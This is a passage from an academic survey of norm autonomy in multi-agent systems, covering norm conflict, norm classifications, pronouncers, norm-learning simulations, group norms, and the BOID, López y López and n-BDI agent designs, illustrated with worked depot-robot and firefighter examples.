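| Changes the norm to "most urgent load first" | 9:15 | 9:45 |

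When A re-ranks its goals, letting urgent loads through ranks highest, by 5 to 4, so A gives up its turn. The norm stays in force, since it entitles A to go first but does not oblige it to. Abandoning the delivery also frees the vehicle, but it makes sense only if the customer can manage without the paper. Changing the deadline lets both agents achieve their goals. This does no harm if the customer will not need the paper before noon, because then only the goals were in conflict, not the interests.

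The hand cart takes 35 minutes, so A can deliver the paper on time if it leaves by 8:40. Only this response gets both loads there by 9:15, though A has to do more work and notice the conflict early enough.

Changing the norm produces the same arrival times as re-ranking goals or altering the deadline, but a different result the next day. Suppose B then asks for the vehicle first, for a load it rates at 5, and A asks second, for a load it rates at 8. A goes first under the new norm, whereas B would go first if A had only re-ranked its goals the day before. A goal-autonomous agent could deal with one morning's conflict by re-ranking, abandoning, altering or generating goals, but only an agent that can change its norms can settle all later conflicts of the same kind.

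This assumes that B has adopted the new norm. If only A has changed its norms, A will claim the vehicle because its load is more urgent, and B will claim it because it asked first. Each agent's goal will be legitimate by its own norms, so A's change will have settled the first conflict but caused a new one.

The new norm also needs more detail than the old one. Everyone can check who asked first, but only the agents know how urgent their loads are, so A could falsely rate its paper a 10. The norm doesn't specify whether B may take the vehicle from A halfway through a journey. Boissier and colleagues warn that if two agents are allowed to interrupt each other without limit, control of a resource may pass back and forth between them. The agents could avoid this by comparing loads only when the vehicle is at the depot.

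### How conflict can help

Muraven argues that an artificial system may be safer with several independent goals that compete. He bases this on research into how people control their own behaviour. People select one goal and suppress the others, but they keep watching for signs that another has become more important. The suppression also weakens with time, so they eventually switch even when the current goal is going well. This keeps them from pursuing any goal to excess. In an artificial system, a badly specified goal would do less damage if it were only one of many.

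In the vehicle example, the conflict also gives A a reason to examine its norm. If A cared only about delivering paper, it would have no reason to doubt "first come, first served", which gives it the vehicle. Its competing goal of letting urgent loads through makes the norm look faulty. If A resolved the conflict by deleting that goal, it would not notice the same fault the next day. Julia Galliers observed in 1990 that it can be important to preserve some conflicts.

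Muraven accepts that such a system would be easily distracted, prone to giving up and possibly less efficient. Work on one goal can also undo progress on another. His evidence comes from people, and he did not build or test an artificial system. He treats the human example as proof that the design works, which is generous because people do a great deal of harm despite their competing goals.

His proposal also fits awkwardly with norm autonomy. He expects that changing or removing a goal after training would probably make the whole system fail, because the goals develop together. If so, A could safely change the order in which it pursues its goals, but abandoning a deep-seated goal would be dangerous.

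### Judging norms by norms

Suppose A wonders whether "most urgent load first" is better than "first come, first served". To compare them, it needs a standard, such as "a good norm does not keep sick people waiting". But that standard is also a norm, so A can ask what justifies it. The questions then either go on forever, lead back to a norm A has already relied on, or stop at a norm A accepts without a reason.

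A designer can end the regress by fixing some higher-order norms, meaning norms about other norms or about how to rank goals. Muraven allows for sacrosanct goals that override all others, which the system could have from the start or learn in training. These goals are hard to choose well. He warns that a system with too rigid a rule against hurting people might be unable to give an injection. An agent is also not norm-autonomous with respect to norms it cannot change, so an agent with fixed norms only partly meets the definition.

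The agent could instead judge each norm by the rest of its norms, none of which is permanently fixed. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that its sailors must rebuild at sea, replacing one plank while they stand on the others. Similarly, A could rely on its norm about sick people while it reconsiders how to share the vehicle, and reconsider the norm about sick people later. This fits Verhagen's definition well, since his agent always starts from an existing norm system. But the reasoning is still circular, and norms that support one another may all be bad. For example, an agent whose norms consistently favoured paper over medicine would find nothing to correct.

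Harry Frankfurt met a similar regress in 1971, when he explained free will in terms of desires about desires. An addict may want a drug and also want to be free of that desire, which raises the question of whether a further desire endorses the second one. Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment settles the question at every higher level. Verhagen (2004), in *Autonomy and Reasoning for Natural and Artificial Agents*, cites Frankfurt's paper, but Frankfurt's answer is hard to apply to software. A program that commits itself has stopped evaluating at some point, and if the designer chose that point, the designer may also have chosen which norm wins.

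In practice, an agent can act without first justifying everything. A and B can settle who gets the vehicle once they find a norm they both accept, and need to look further only if they disagree about that norm. The regress therefore does not make norm autonomy impossible to build, but it does mean that an agent's judgement of legitimacy is only as good as the norms it relies on at the time.

### Rewriting norms to suit oneself

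Suppose A always carries paper and replaces "first come, first served" with "paper goes first". Its goal of having the vehicle is now legitimate every morning. If an agent can replace any norm that blocks its goals, calling those goals legitimate means little more than that the agent wants to achieve them.

Such freedom would also undermine accountability, because nobody can hold an agent to its own standards if it changes them whenever it falls short. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, most people want to govern themselves partly because they want to be accountable for what they do.

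Immanuel Kant would have denied that A was acting autonomously. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded inclinations as external to the will's law-making, so a person who lets them decide is not autonomous. He also excluded from this law-making the circumstances that make one person different from another. On this view, A could not justify the norm "loads carried by A go first", because that norm depends on being A. It could defend "most urgent load first", since any agent might have an urgent load. But a general rule can still be selfish, because "paper goes first" does not mention A either, and A is the only agent that benefits from it.

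Another reply is that legitimacy is social. Norms concern dealings between agents, so A cannot make its goal legitimate for everyone by editing its own memory. B also judges A's goals. Jürgen Habermas, whom Verhagen also cites, held that anyone who claims that a norm is right owes others reasons and must answer their objections. A would therefore have to convince B to give way, but the fact that A carries paper gives B no reason to do so.

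This stops a lone agent from legitimising whatever it wants, but a group still can. Nine paper carriers could agree that paper goes first and outvote the one agent with medicine. A powerful agent could also take the vehicle without convincing anyone. The regress returns too, because B needs its own norms to judge A's reasons.

A designer could therefore let agents change the norms but fix the procedure for changing them, in line with Boella and colleagues' definition of a normative multi-agent system. At the depot, a fixed rule might delay every new norm until the following day, so that A could not rewrite the norm at 8:25 to win the vehicle at nine. A would still gain from the change if it expected to carry paper the next day, so the designer might also require the consent of every agent that stands to lose. But procedures that make selfish changes difficult can also hinder good ones. Under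 this requirement, A could veto "most urgent load first", and the medicine would go on arriving late.

### From levels to influences

Researchers later defined autonomy in many other ways. Verhagen complained in 2004 that recent work on artificial agents was unsystematic and took little notice of theories from outside the field. In the same volume, *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems* (Carabelea, Boissier and Florea, 2004) classified forms of autonomy and distinguished an external perspective from an internal one. From the external perspective, an agent is autonomous with respect to a second agent, for a given function in a given context, if the second does not impose the first's behaviour. Extended to norms, this definition makes an agent autonomous as long as it can disobey them. This is a weaker kind of norm autonomy than Verhagen's, since the agent need not be able to change any norms.

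Researchers also used the ladder in work on adjustable autonomy, in which an agent's level of autonomy changes with the situation. A depot might let its robots choose their own deliveries on quiet mornings but only their own routes during the rush. Boissier and colleagues describe a 2009 scheme that classifies systems by who decides when the level changes. It reserves "adjustable" for systems where only a human operator decides, and uses "adaptive" where only the agent decides and "mixed initiative" where either can.

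In *Adjustable Autonomy* (2009), van der Vecht adopted a scale that runs from carrying out orders, through choosing plans and goals, to norm autonomy. But he defined autonomy itself as an agent's control over outside influences on its decisions. *Influence-based autonomy levels in agent Decision-making* (2007) had treated autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how far other agents intervene in a decision. An agent that follows advice becomes less autonomous by the 2007 measure, but by van der Vecht's definition it can remain autonomous if it controls how far the advice affects it.

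His agents process outside events separately from making decisions. When a message or observation arrives, explicit rules determine how it affects the agent's beliefs and goals, and the agent then uses those beliefs and goals to decide what to do. An organisation's norms can be written as such rules. For example, the norm that firefighters obey their commander could become a rule that turns each of the commander's orders into a goal. The agent can also reason about the rules and choose a different attitude towards others. A firefighter that loses contact with the commander might start to act on its own observations.

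Van der Vecht tested the model in simulations of a fire brigade dealing with several fires. The brigade could work under central command or let coordination emerge from the firefighters' own decisions, and in one experiment the firefighters adjusted their own autonomy. Adjusting its autonomy gives an agent considerable control over how norms affect it, but this falls short of norm autonomy in Verhagen's sense, because a firefighter that stops taking orders changes how it responds to the brigade's norms without changing the norms themselves.

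## Institution, group and individual, 1999–2016

What an agent must do to change a norm depends on whose norm it is, which is why no single firefighter could repeal the brigade's norms. An agent can drop a personal norm by changing its mind. To change a group's norm, it has to change what the other members expect, and to change an institution's norm, it usually needs official authority or a vote.

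### Rules, social norms and personal norms

The philosopher Raimo Tuomela classified norms by what they are based on. Rules come from an authority and are based on agreement. A depot manager's order that robots stay out of the loading bay before nine is a rule, and the manager can attach a formal sanction to it.

Social norms rest on mutual belief, meaning that the members of a group believe they ought to act in a certain way and each believes that the others believe it too. For example, robots on the morning shift might let the one with the heaviest load take the lift first, although nobody told them to. A social norm can hold across a whole society or within a single group. The sanctions for breaking it are social, such as disapproval or exclusion.

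Personal norms do not depend on an authority or on other people's beliefs. An agent may follow one out of conscience or because it thinks the norm is prudent.

| | Institution's rule | Group's social norm | Personal norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | An authority | Nobody in particular | The agent |
| What keeps it in force | Agreement, often backed by formal sanctions | Mutual belief, backed by social sanctions | Conscience or prudence |
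| Who can change it | Whoever the institution empowers | Enough members, by no longer expecting it of each other | The agent |

The last row is an inference from the other two and not part of Tuomela's account. It implies that the most official norms can be the easiest to change. A manager can repeal a rule with one message. But every robot on the shift could privately think the norm about heavy loads is silly and still follow it, because each believes the others expect it to. A robot that wants to end the norm has to change what the others believe about one another, and a public announcement does this better than private conversations.

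Boella and colleagues report that the sociologist Göran Therborn drew a different main distinction, between institutions and the personal and moral norms of everyday dealings. An agent in an institution gets its norms from its role there, so it can acquire a whole set of norms at once by taking a job, without judging any of them individually.

### Conventions, contracts and private norms

In *Autonomous agents with norms* (1999), Frank Dignum proposed a different division for artificial agents, into convention, contract and private levels. Conventions apply throughout a society, contracts bind particular agents to each other, and private norms concern the agent alone. He used deontic logic to model the norms and sketched a BDI agent that takes them into account.

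Dignum also used the theory of speech acts to explain where some norms come from. A speech act is something a speaker does by saying something, such as promising or ordering. Suppose robot A tells robot B, "I will take your parcel up by nine", and B accepts. In a simplified notation, the result is:

O(A, B, *parcel upstairs by nine*)

A now has a new obligation to B. The two robots have created a norm without a designer or a manager, which agents that can only accept or reject other people's norms could not do. B can release A from the promise, but A cannot release itself, so neither robot controls the norm as fully as it controls a personal one.

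Dignum's private norms correspond roughly to Tuomela's personal norms, but Dignum's other levels do not match Tuomela's other classes. A legislature's law and a custom of queueing both apply to a whole society, so both would have to belong to Dignum's convention level. Tuomela puts them in different classes, because the law comes from an authority and the custom rests on mutual belief. A's promise to B rests on agreement, as Tuomela's rules do, but no authority issued it. The shift's norm about heavy loads has no obvious place among Dignum's levels, since it is too local for a convention and nobody contracted to follow it.

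The word "convention" adds to the confusion. For Tennenholtz it meant any law that leaves only one joint action, whatever the law's origin.

### One conflict at three levels

Suppose a robot on the morning shift holds the personal norm that whoever finds a spill clears it up. The shift's norm is that deliveries come first and spills wait until ten. At half past eight the robot finds an oil spill. Clearing it up immediately is a legitimate goal under the robot's own norm but not under the shift's.

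The robot could clear the oil and deliver its parcels late, but the other robots might then stop swapping delivery slots with it. Or it could leave the oil and keep its good standing. Either way, both norms remain in force, and the same conflict will arise at the next spill.

The manager then issues a rule that robots must clear any spill near the lift at once. The rule overrides the shift's norm because the shift belongs to the depot and its members accept the manager's authority there. The depot will no longer penalise a robot for a late delivery if it stopped to clear up oil. The other robots may still resent the delay, because the manager can change the depot's penalties without changing what the robots expect of each other. If the manager tells the whole shift at the same time, the old norm will probably fade faster, because each robot will know that the others have heard the rule.

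The manager might instead have ruled that only the cleaning crew may touch spills, which would also override the robot's personal norm. The robot could obey while still believing that whoever finds a spill should clear it up, or it could obey and give up that belief. An observer could not tell which it had done until the manager withdrew the rule, when only a robot that had kept the belief would go back to clearing spills.

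If the robot had also promised to take B's parcel up by nine, the manager's rule might excuse it from any penalty for being late, but B could still reasonably expect a warning. A full description of the morning needs both Tuomela's scheme and Dignum's, because Tuomela's has no separate category for what the robot owes B and Dignum's has none for what the shift expects.

In both schemes, the institution's rule, here the manager's, prevails only because the robots hold a further norm that the manager's rules outrank the shift's customs. A robot that ranked its conscience above the manager's rules would act differently.

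### The pronouncer

Magnus Boman, who wrote with Verhagen about norms and autonomy in 1999, proposed a practical way to bring a group's norms into an individual's decisions. The agent would consult an adviser called a pronouncer. In *UBU*, Boman, Åberg and colleagues (1999) described a pronouncer for a team of simulated soccer players in the RoboCup competition. They noted that "pronouncer" implies formal and authoritative advice, whereas "oracle" would also imply good advice. They decided to call the adviser a "decision module" instead, but kept using "pronouncer" as well.

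To get advice, a player describes its situation as a decision tree of the available actions, their possible outcomes, and the probability and desirability of each outcome. The pronouncer evaluates the tree and recommends an action. If the players cared only about their individual results, the pronouncer could simply pick the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. To make the players act as a team, Boman and colleagues added group constraints, which can change which action ranks highest.

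In an example with invented numbers, a defender can dribble past an opponent or pass back to the goalkeeper. Dribbling succeeds 80 per cent of the time and is then worth 10, but losing the ball is worth −20. The pass is safe and worth 3.

- Dribble: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Pass: 3

A calculator would recommend dribbling. If a team norm forbids defenders from taking more than a 10 per cent risk of losing the ball near their own goal, the pronouncer rules out dribbling and recommends the pass.

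Making a lost ball count for more in the tree does not reliably enforce the norm. If a lost ball is valued at −30, dribbling is worth only 2, less than the pass. But if an opponent moves closer to the goalkeeper and the value of the pass falls to 1, dribbling has the higher value again, although its risk is still twice what the norm allows. Boman and colleagues concluded that changing the weights in a tree is not enough to produce socially rational agents. They kept the constraints in a separate store of information for each agent, and the pronouncer evaluates the tree against it.

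This store also lets agents have different obligations. In a system of 200 agents, one agent might have obligations to all 200 and further obligations to two partly overlapping coalitions of 20 and 25 members. Its obligations would change as coalitions formed and broke up. Boman and colleagues suggested that an agent learns to function socially by updating its store to suit its current coalitions.

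Agents can describe an outcome as "quite probable" or a result as "most undesirable" instead of giving exact numbers, and the pronouncer works with the range of values that fit the description. An agent can also record how far it believes other agents' reports, and how well one agent judges the credibility of another.

The pronouncer is separate from the agents, so it cannot make them act. A defender that thinks its team's norm is too cautious could ask for advice and dribble anyway. A pronouncer would therefore suit agents that decide for themselves whether to follow a norm, but Boman and colleagues assumed that agents always act on the advice. Under that assumption, if the pronouncer never recommends a forbidden action, the norm is a hard constraint, as it is under a social law. For an agent that may ignore the advice, the norm is a soft constraint, but the agent is norm-autonomous only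 if it can also change the constraints that the pronouncer applies.

The soccer team provided little evidence either way. Younes (1998), in *Current Tools for Assisting Intelligent Agents in Real-time Decision Making*, tested pronouncers built on existing decision software. They advised a player that could not see the ball on whether to move or wait, and a player that had the ball on what to do with it. The pronouncers took at most about a tenth of a second, but Younes left testing them in RoboCup for later. In Paris, the team won one match and lost three with a version that never called the pronouncer. Boman, Andreasen and colleagues (*UBU: Pronouncers in RoboCup teams*) had implemented the idea only in part by the time of a competition in Singapore.

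### Learning what the group wants

A pronouncer can apply a group's norms only if somebody has already stored them. Verhagen used a simulation, published in the *Social Science Computer Review* in 2001, to study how agents might learn them. In most simulations of norm emergence, agents learn only from the results of their own actions. *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation* lists Verhagen's among the few in which agents learn by communicating.

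Each of Verhagen's agents chose among four actions using two models: a self-model, which contained its own evaluation of the actions, and a group model, which contained its estimate of the group's evaluation. The agent corrected its group model when other agents commented on its choices.

Autonomy in this simulation is a number that determines how far an agent relies on its self-model. The robot that found the oil can illustrate this, with invented ratings. Its self-model gives 0.8 to clearing the oil and 0.5 to delivering first, while its group model gives 0.2 and 0.9. If the robot's autonomy is *a*, a simple way to combine the two is:

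value = *a* × (self-model rating) + (1 − *a*) × (group-model rating)

| Autonomy | Clear the oil | Deliver first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | Deliver |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.74 | Deliver |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.58 | Clear |

Verhagen combined each of these three values of autonomy with three values of leadership, 1, 2 and 10, which determined how much the leader's comments counted. At 1 the leader had no more influence than anyone else, so the agents learned norms from their peers, while at 10 they learned them largely from the leader. He ran each combination with two starting models of the group, making 18 set-ups in all. The agents began either with a random group model or by assuming that the group's evaluation matched their own.

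He measured the spread of a norm separately from its internalisation. A norm spreads as the agents' group models, which represent what the group wants, become more alike. An agent internalises a norm as its self-model comes to match its group model. The distinction is useful because all the robots on a shift could know that the group puts deliveries first while none of them thinks it should.

Verhagen presented the results as a prompt for further thought and research. He singled out the conclusion that agents with no other information about a new group did better when they started by assuming that it shared their views than when they started from a random model. He drew no conclusion about autonomy or leadership in his summary, although these settings bear most directly on how to combine order with independence.

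Part of the advantage may come from how internalising is measured. An agent that assumes the group shares its views starts with two identical models, so it appears to have internalised the group's norms before it has learned any of them, while an agent with a random group model starts with a gap between the two. A fairer comparison would measure how the gap changed from its starting point, or how accurately the agents came to predict each other's comments.

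The simulation also has little bearing on norm autonomy, because the agents accepted the group's norms without judging whether they were good. An agent with an autonomy of 0.8 gave less weight to the group, but the designer had fixed that weight, and it stayed the same whatever the group wanted. A robot would learn to leave oil on the floor in a careless shift by the same process that would teach it to clear up the oil in a careful one. To test norm autonomy, Verhagen would have needed agents that could reject a comment because of the norm behind it, or try to persuade the others to want something else.

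### Norms addressed to groups

Verhagen's agents learned norms that each of them could follow alone. Many norms address a group as a whole, and then it may be unclear who has to do anything. Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2016), in *Group norms for multi-agent organisations*, separated three sets of agents. The addressees are those to whom the norm applies, the actors are those who should carry it out, and the responsible agents are those who must see that it is upheld and who face the sanction if it is not. (The Dignum here is Virginia Dignum.)

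In a norm about a single agent, the addressee, the actor and the responsible party are usually the same. But when the law requires children under 16 to attend school, the children are the addressees and the actors, while their parents are responsible. A removal company that contracts to move a piano is the addressee and is responsible, but it may have to hire specialists to do the lifting.

Actors can act one by one, through a representative, or all together, and responsibility can fall in the same three ways. Aldewereld and colleagues give an example of each combination:

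| | Each member is responsible | A representative is responsible | The whole group is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member acts | Reviewers must return their reviews on time | Employees do a task, and management takes the blame if it goes wrong | Every child cleans its own table, or the class loses its break |
| A representative acts | The group leader submits a report, or every student fails | The secretary takes minutes, and the chairman answers for them | The child who broke a flowerpot confesses, or the class loses its break |
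| All act together | More than three children may not enter a shop together | Doctoral students pack their supervisor's things, or the supervisor gets the blame | The class cleans the room together, or loses its break |

The rows require different amounts of coordination. Reviewers can work at any time before the deadline, while people lifting a table have to lift at the same moment. When one report is enough for a whole team, the members need to agree on who will write it, or they may produce several or none.

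The formal version of a group obligation names all three sets. In a simplified notation, where *G* is the addressees, *A* the actors and *R* the responsible agents, it reads:

O(*G*, *A*, *R*: *φ* before *δ*)

For the depot, this could be O(*morning shift*, *robot 4*, *shift leader*: *bay clear* before *nine o'clock*). The deadline *δ* must arrive eventually. If the actors bring about *φ* before then, nobody can violate the obligation afterwards. If they do not, a violation occurs at the deadline, and the record lists all three sets. The actors violate a prohibition as soon as they do what it forbids, and its end date may never come.

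Under this definition, robot 4 meets its obligation if it clears the bay at 8:50, even if a lorry fills the bay again at 8:55. Aldewereld and colleagues cover only obligations to achieve something and leave obligations to maintain it for later work. They also assume that the actors can do what the norm requires.

To connect responsibility with action, they use a relation of power between roles. An agent with power over another can have it do any task that belongs to its role, and the other must comply without question. The shift leader may be unable to lift a crate, but it can ensure that the bay is clear if it has power over robots that can. The definition requires a representative who is responsible for what others do to have power over them. This fits parents and schoolchildren fairly well. Without the requirement, a designer could cause one agent to be penalized for something it could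 not prevent.

The flowerpot example fits this account poorly. Under the formula, the class has power over the guilty child because that child acts on its behalf. But the other children may not know who broke the pot, and they cannot give the culprit an order to confess that must be obeyed without question. The teacher's threat may still work through social pressure, which is how Tuomela's social norms are enforced, but the model has no term for this pressure.

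Aldewereld and colleagues also use "group norm" differently from Tuomela. Tuomela's group norms belong to the group whose beliefs sustain them, while theirs are aimed at a group, and anyone might have made them. In the flowerpot example, the class never agreed to lose its break, and the threat would stand even if the children's expectations changed. A group, like a single robot, can therefore be the addressee of a norm without having any say in it.

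The agents in this model can work out whether they are addressees, actors or responsible agents, and so whether to do a task, delegate it or supervise it. They take the norm as given. If a designer also let them revise their norms, an actor could change a norm and the responsible agent would be sanctioned for the result. For example, robot 4 could decide that crates may wait in the bay until ten, and the shift leader would receive the sanction at nine. The designer could make robot 4 share the penalty, or require the leader's consent before any actor changes a norm the leader is responsible for.

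## Weighing norms against goals, 2000–2025

An agent that cannot revise a norm can still decide whether to obey it. From 2000 onwards, researchers designed programs that make this decision by weighing norms against the agent's goals. These designs are easiest to compare on a single case, such as the one in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues. A firefighter is searching a burning building for victims. The brigade's norm obliges firefighters to abort a rescue that becomes too risky. This firefighter has already decided to continue and wants both to save the remaining victims and to survive.

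### Ranking obligations and desires

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, designed an agent that faces more demands than it can meet. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each of these is a component made up of conditional rules, and a rule *a* → *w* lets the agent conclude *w* when *a* holds. The firefighter could have four rules:

- Belief: flames close by → risky
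- Obligation: risky → abort
- Intention: always → do not abort
- Desire: always → do not abort

The desire comes from wanting to save more victims, which the firefighter can do only if it stays.

The agent starts with its observations, in this example that there are flames nearby, and collects its conclusions in a set *E*. It may apply a rule *a* → *w* if *E* contains *a* and does not contain the negation of *w*. When several rules are applicable, the agent applies the one with the highest priority, adds *w* and its logical consequences to *E*, and checks the rules again. It stops when no rule adds anything new, and then plans how to carry out the result.

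The firefighter's belief rule adds "risky". If obligations come next, the obligation rule adds "abort", which blocks the other two rules. If desires come next, the desire rule adds "do not abort", which blocks the obligation rule.

Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 orders of priority. Broersen and colleagues considered only the six that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires override its beliefs is prone to wishful thinking. For example, if it wanted a long holiday, it would conclude that it was having one, even though it could not get time off work. They call an agent social if its obligations override its desires, selfish if its desires override its obligations, and stable if its intentions override both.

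| Order after beliefs | Type | What the firefighter does |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations, intentions, desires | Social | Aborts |
| Obligations, desires, intentions | Social | Aborts |
| Intentions, obligations, desires | Social and stable | Stays |
| Intentions, desires, obligations | Selfish and stable | Stays |
| Desires, intentions, obligations | Selfish | Stays |
| Desires, obligations, intentions | Selfish | Stays |

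The social and stable firefighter breaks the norm, even though it ranks obligations above desires, because it has already decided to finish the rescue. Broersen and colleagues defend ranking intentions above obligations by arguing that intentions exist to make behaviour stable. Someone who plans to go to the cinema and then remembers an obligation to visit their mother still goes to the cinema, unless they reconsider. A firefighter with this ranking would need something else to make it reconsider as the fire spread.

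The firefighter also wants to survive. This desire, "risky → abort", conflicts with its desire to save victims, so the agent must also rank its desires against each other. If survival ranks first, even a selfish firefighter leaves the building, though not because of the norm.

Broersen and colleagues listed 15 kinds of conflict, from a clash between two beliefs to one that involves all four components. In their most complex example, an agent intends to go to a conference and believes that a secretary has booked it an expensive flight. It is obliged not to spend too much but desires to stay in a good hotel. After applying a rule from another component, the agent returns to its beliefs and can then work out that the expensive flight and limited budget leave enough money only for a cheap hotel. They programmed the example in a prototype, where the social agent chose the cheap hotel and the selfish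 agent chose the good one.

Some conflicts require the agent to look further ahead. In an example from Frank Dignum and colleagues in 2000, Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and he must tell Bob if he isn't going to do Bob's task. The task may be trivial, but failing to warn Bob would make Al look unreliable. If Al compared only the two promises, he would overlook the duty to warn, because it arises only once he decides against Bob. A fuller version of BOID therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions before choosing one. Broersen and colleagues left open how it should choose. They suggested, among other options, picking a set at random or picking the one that overlaps most with the others, and accepted that every option had drawbacks.

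A BOID agent can take some circumstances into account, since the obligation to abort applies only when the firefighter believes that the situation is risky. Criado and colleagues therefore go too far when they object that such an agent follows a rigid procedure and cannot decide about a norm according to its circumstances. But the order of priority never changes while the agent runs, so a social firefighter would abandon a victim an arm's length away as readily as one on another floor, unless the designer had written a rule to distinguish the two cases.

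BOID also leaves the origin of obligations largely unexplained. The agent updates all four components after each round of decisions, so its obligations could change, but Broersen and colleagues explain this step only for intentions, where the agent's latest choices become its prior intentions for the next round. A later extension, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts's *BOID\** (2022), is part of a project on how agents adopt future goals, choose between them and form intentions.

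### Motivations and membership

BOID's priorities apply to whole components, whereas the agent in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies* (López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, 2004) compares particular goals. The agent's motivations are preferences that determine how important its goals are. Given motivations *M* and a set of goals *G*, the function imp(*M*, *G*) returns the goals' importance as a number, so the same goals can become more or less important if the motivations change. López y López and colleagues assume that this function exists and do not explain how to calculate it.

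The agent first decides whether to join a society at all. It considers which of its goals the society would help with and which its duties there would hinder, and joins if:

imp(*M*, goals helped) ≥ imp(*M*, goals hindered)

Suppose the firefighter rates saving lives at 9, which the brigade makes possible, and having its evenings free at 4, which the brigade's norms hinder. It joins and adopts all the brigade's norms that apply to it, without committing to obey every one.

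The agent stays as long as the condition holds. It may also stay because it has decided to comply with a norm but has not yet done so, owes another member a favour, belongs to a group that needs its help, or is under threat. For example, a borrower cannot leave a credit bureau before repaying the loan, even if it no longer needs the bureau.

An agent can respond to a bad norm by leaving the group that has it. A firefighter who thinks the brigade's norm about risky rescues causes too many deaths may be unable to repeal it, but can resign once the brigade's norms hinder the firefighter's goals more than membership helps them. Resigning leaves the norm in force for everyone else, and it helps little if every other brigade has the same norm.

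*A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, by the same researchers, describes how a member decides whether to comply. In this framework, a norm includes the goals it requires, the agents it addresses, those who benefit, the context in which it applies, any exceptions, and any rewards and punishments. For the brigade's norm, the required goal is to be outside the building, the context is a risky rescue, and the punishment might be dismissal. The norm sets a goal rather than an action, so the firefighter can choose its own way out.

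López y López and colleagues describe one way of deciding in detail, which they call the pressured strategy. The agent obeys only if a punishment threatens something it cares about:

| | Punishment hinders none of the agent's goals | Punishment hinders some of its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Norm hinders none of the agent's goals | Reject | Comply |
| Norm hinders some of its goals | Reject | Comply if the goals at risk from punishment matter more |

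Suppose the firefighter assigns a value of 7 to saving the next victim and 5 to keeping its job. It breaks the norm and stays, because it values saving the victim more than avoiding dismissal. If it valued its job at 8, it would obey and leave.

The decision then changes the agent's goals. A firefighter that obeys adds the goal of being outside and deletes the goal of saving the next victim. One that disobeys deletes the goal of keeping its job, because the model assumes that punishment always follows. An agent that obeys a norm with a reward also deletes any goal that the reward will achieve, since somebody else will now bring it about.

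The strategy is least attractive in the top left cell of the table, where the agent rejects a norm it could follow without losing anything, just because nobody will punish it. Criado and colleagues criticise the whole framework for this, saying its agents have no motivation to comply if they know nothing about enforcement. The objection holds for the pressured strategy but not for everything López y López and colleagues propose. They mention other strategies and allow for social codes, which an agent may find satisfying to follow even though they carry no punishment.

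Their framework also includes legislation norms, which permit certain members to issue new norms and abolish old ones. These members could repeal the norm about risky rescues or add an exception to it. But the framework's three reasoning processes cover only adopting a norm, deciding whether to comply with it, and updating goals afterwards, not how a legislator would recognise a bad norm or choose a better one.

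### Norms held by degrees

The firefighter in BOID and the pressured firefighter both need to know whether the rescue is risky. Criado and colleagues designed n-BDI for agents that cannot be sure of such things. In n-BDI, each belief, desire and intention has a degree between 0 and 1, and the firefighter believes to degree 0.5 that the rescue is risky.

An n-BDI agent keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions in separate stores called contexts. Two further contexts hold the norms in force and the instances of those norms that currently apply. A norm is a general rule, such as "firefighters must abort a risky rescue until the fire is out". An instance applies that rule to a particular firefighter in a particular building. Bridge rules connect the contexts by taking statements from one or more of them and adding a conclusion to another.

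The firefighter begins by estimating how important the norm is. Three experts, who might be its instructor, its boss and the leader of its team, rate the norm at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The firefighter trusts an expert less the further that expert's rating lies from the others:

reliability = 1 − average distance from the other ratings

- First expert: 1 − (0.55 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.7
- Second expert: 1 − (0.55 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.425
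- Third expert: 1 − (0.05 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.675

The norm's importance is the average rating, weighted by reliability. The firefighter multiplies each rating by that expert's reliability, which gives 0.525, 0.085 and 0.54. It then divides the total of these products by the total of the reliabilities:

1.15 / 1.8 = 0.64

A plain average would be 0.58. The weighting protects the firefighter from an expert who is badly wrong, but it would also discount the only expert who was right.

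A bridge rule then creates an instance of the norm. Its relevance is the product of the norm's importance, the degree to which the firefighter believes the rescue is risky, and the degree to which it believes it is on duty as a firefighter:

0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32

If the firefighter later comes to believe to degree 0.2 that the fire is out, it subtracts this and the relevance falls to 0.12.

Next, the firefighter calculates its willingness to comply. It takes the probability-weighted average of how much it wants each consequence of obeying, and subtracts the same average for disobeying. Aborting is a certain consequence of obeying, but the firefighter has no desire for or against it, so its value is 0. The firefighter wants its own survival and the victims' survival, both to degree 1. It has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if it aborts, and a 25 per cent chance of saving another victim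 if it stays, because the nearest one is far away. The norm carries no sanction or reward.

- Obey: (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.33
- Disobey: (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 1) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2
- Willingness: 0.33 − 0.2 = 0.13

In this example, the firefighter is willing to obey if the result is above 0.05. It therefore forms a new desire to abort, whose strength is the relevance of the instance multiplied by the willingness:

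0.32 × 0.13 = 0.04

The firefighter has a plan for achieving this desire, so it drops its intention to continue and leaves the building.

Criado and colleagues do not fully explain the last step. The desire to abort has a strength of 0.04 and the desire to save the victims has a strength of 1, but they do not calculate how the weaker desire prevails. The test of willingness also does not include the norm's importance. If all three experts had rated the norm at 0.1, the willingness would still be 0.13 and the firefighter would still form a desire to abort, with a strength of about 0.007. The experts' views could affect what the firefighter does only if it then compared the strengths of its desires.

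### The same fire in three designs

Small changes to the case show which factors affect each design's decision. In the table below, the BOID firefighter ranks obligations directly after beliefs, the pressured firefighter cares about the next victim, and the n-BDI firefighter values its own life and the victims' lives equally. The figures in brackets are the n-BDI firefighter's willingness to comply.

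| Situation | BOID | Pressured strategy | n-BDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case as described, with no sanction | Obeys | Disobeys | Obeys (0.13) |
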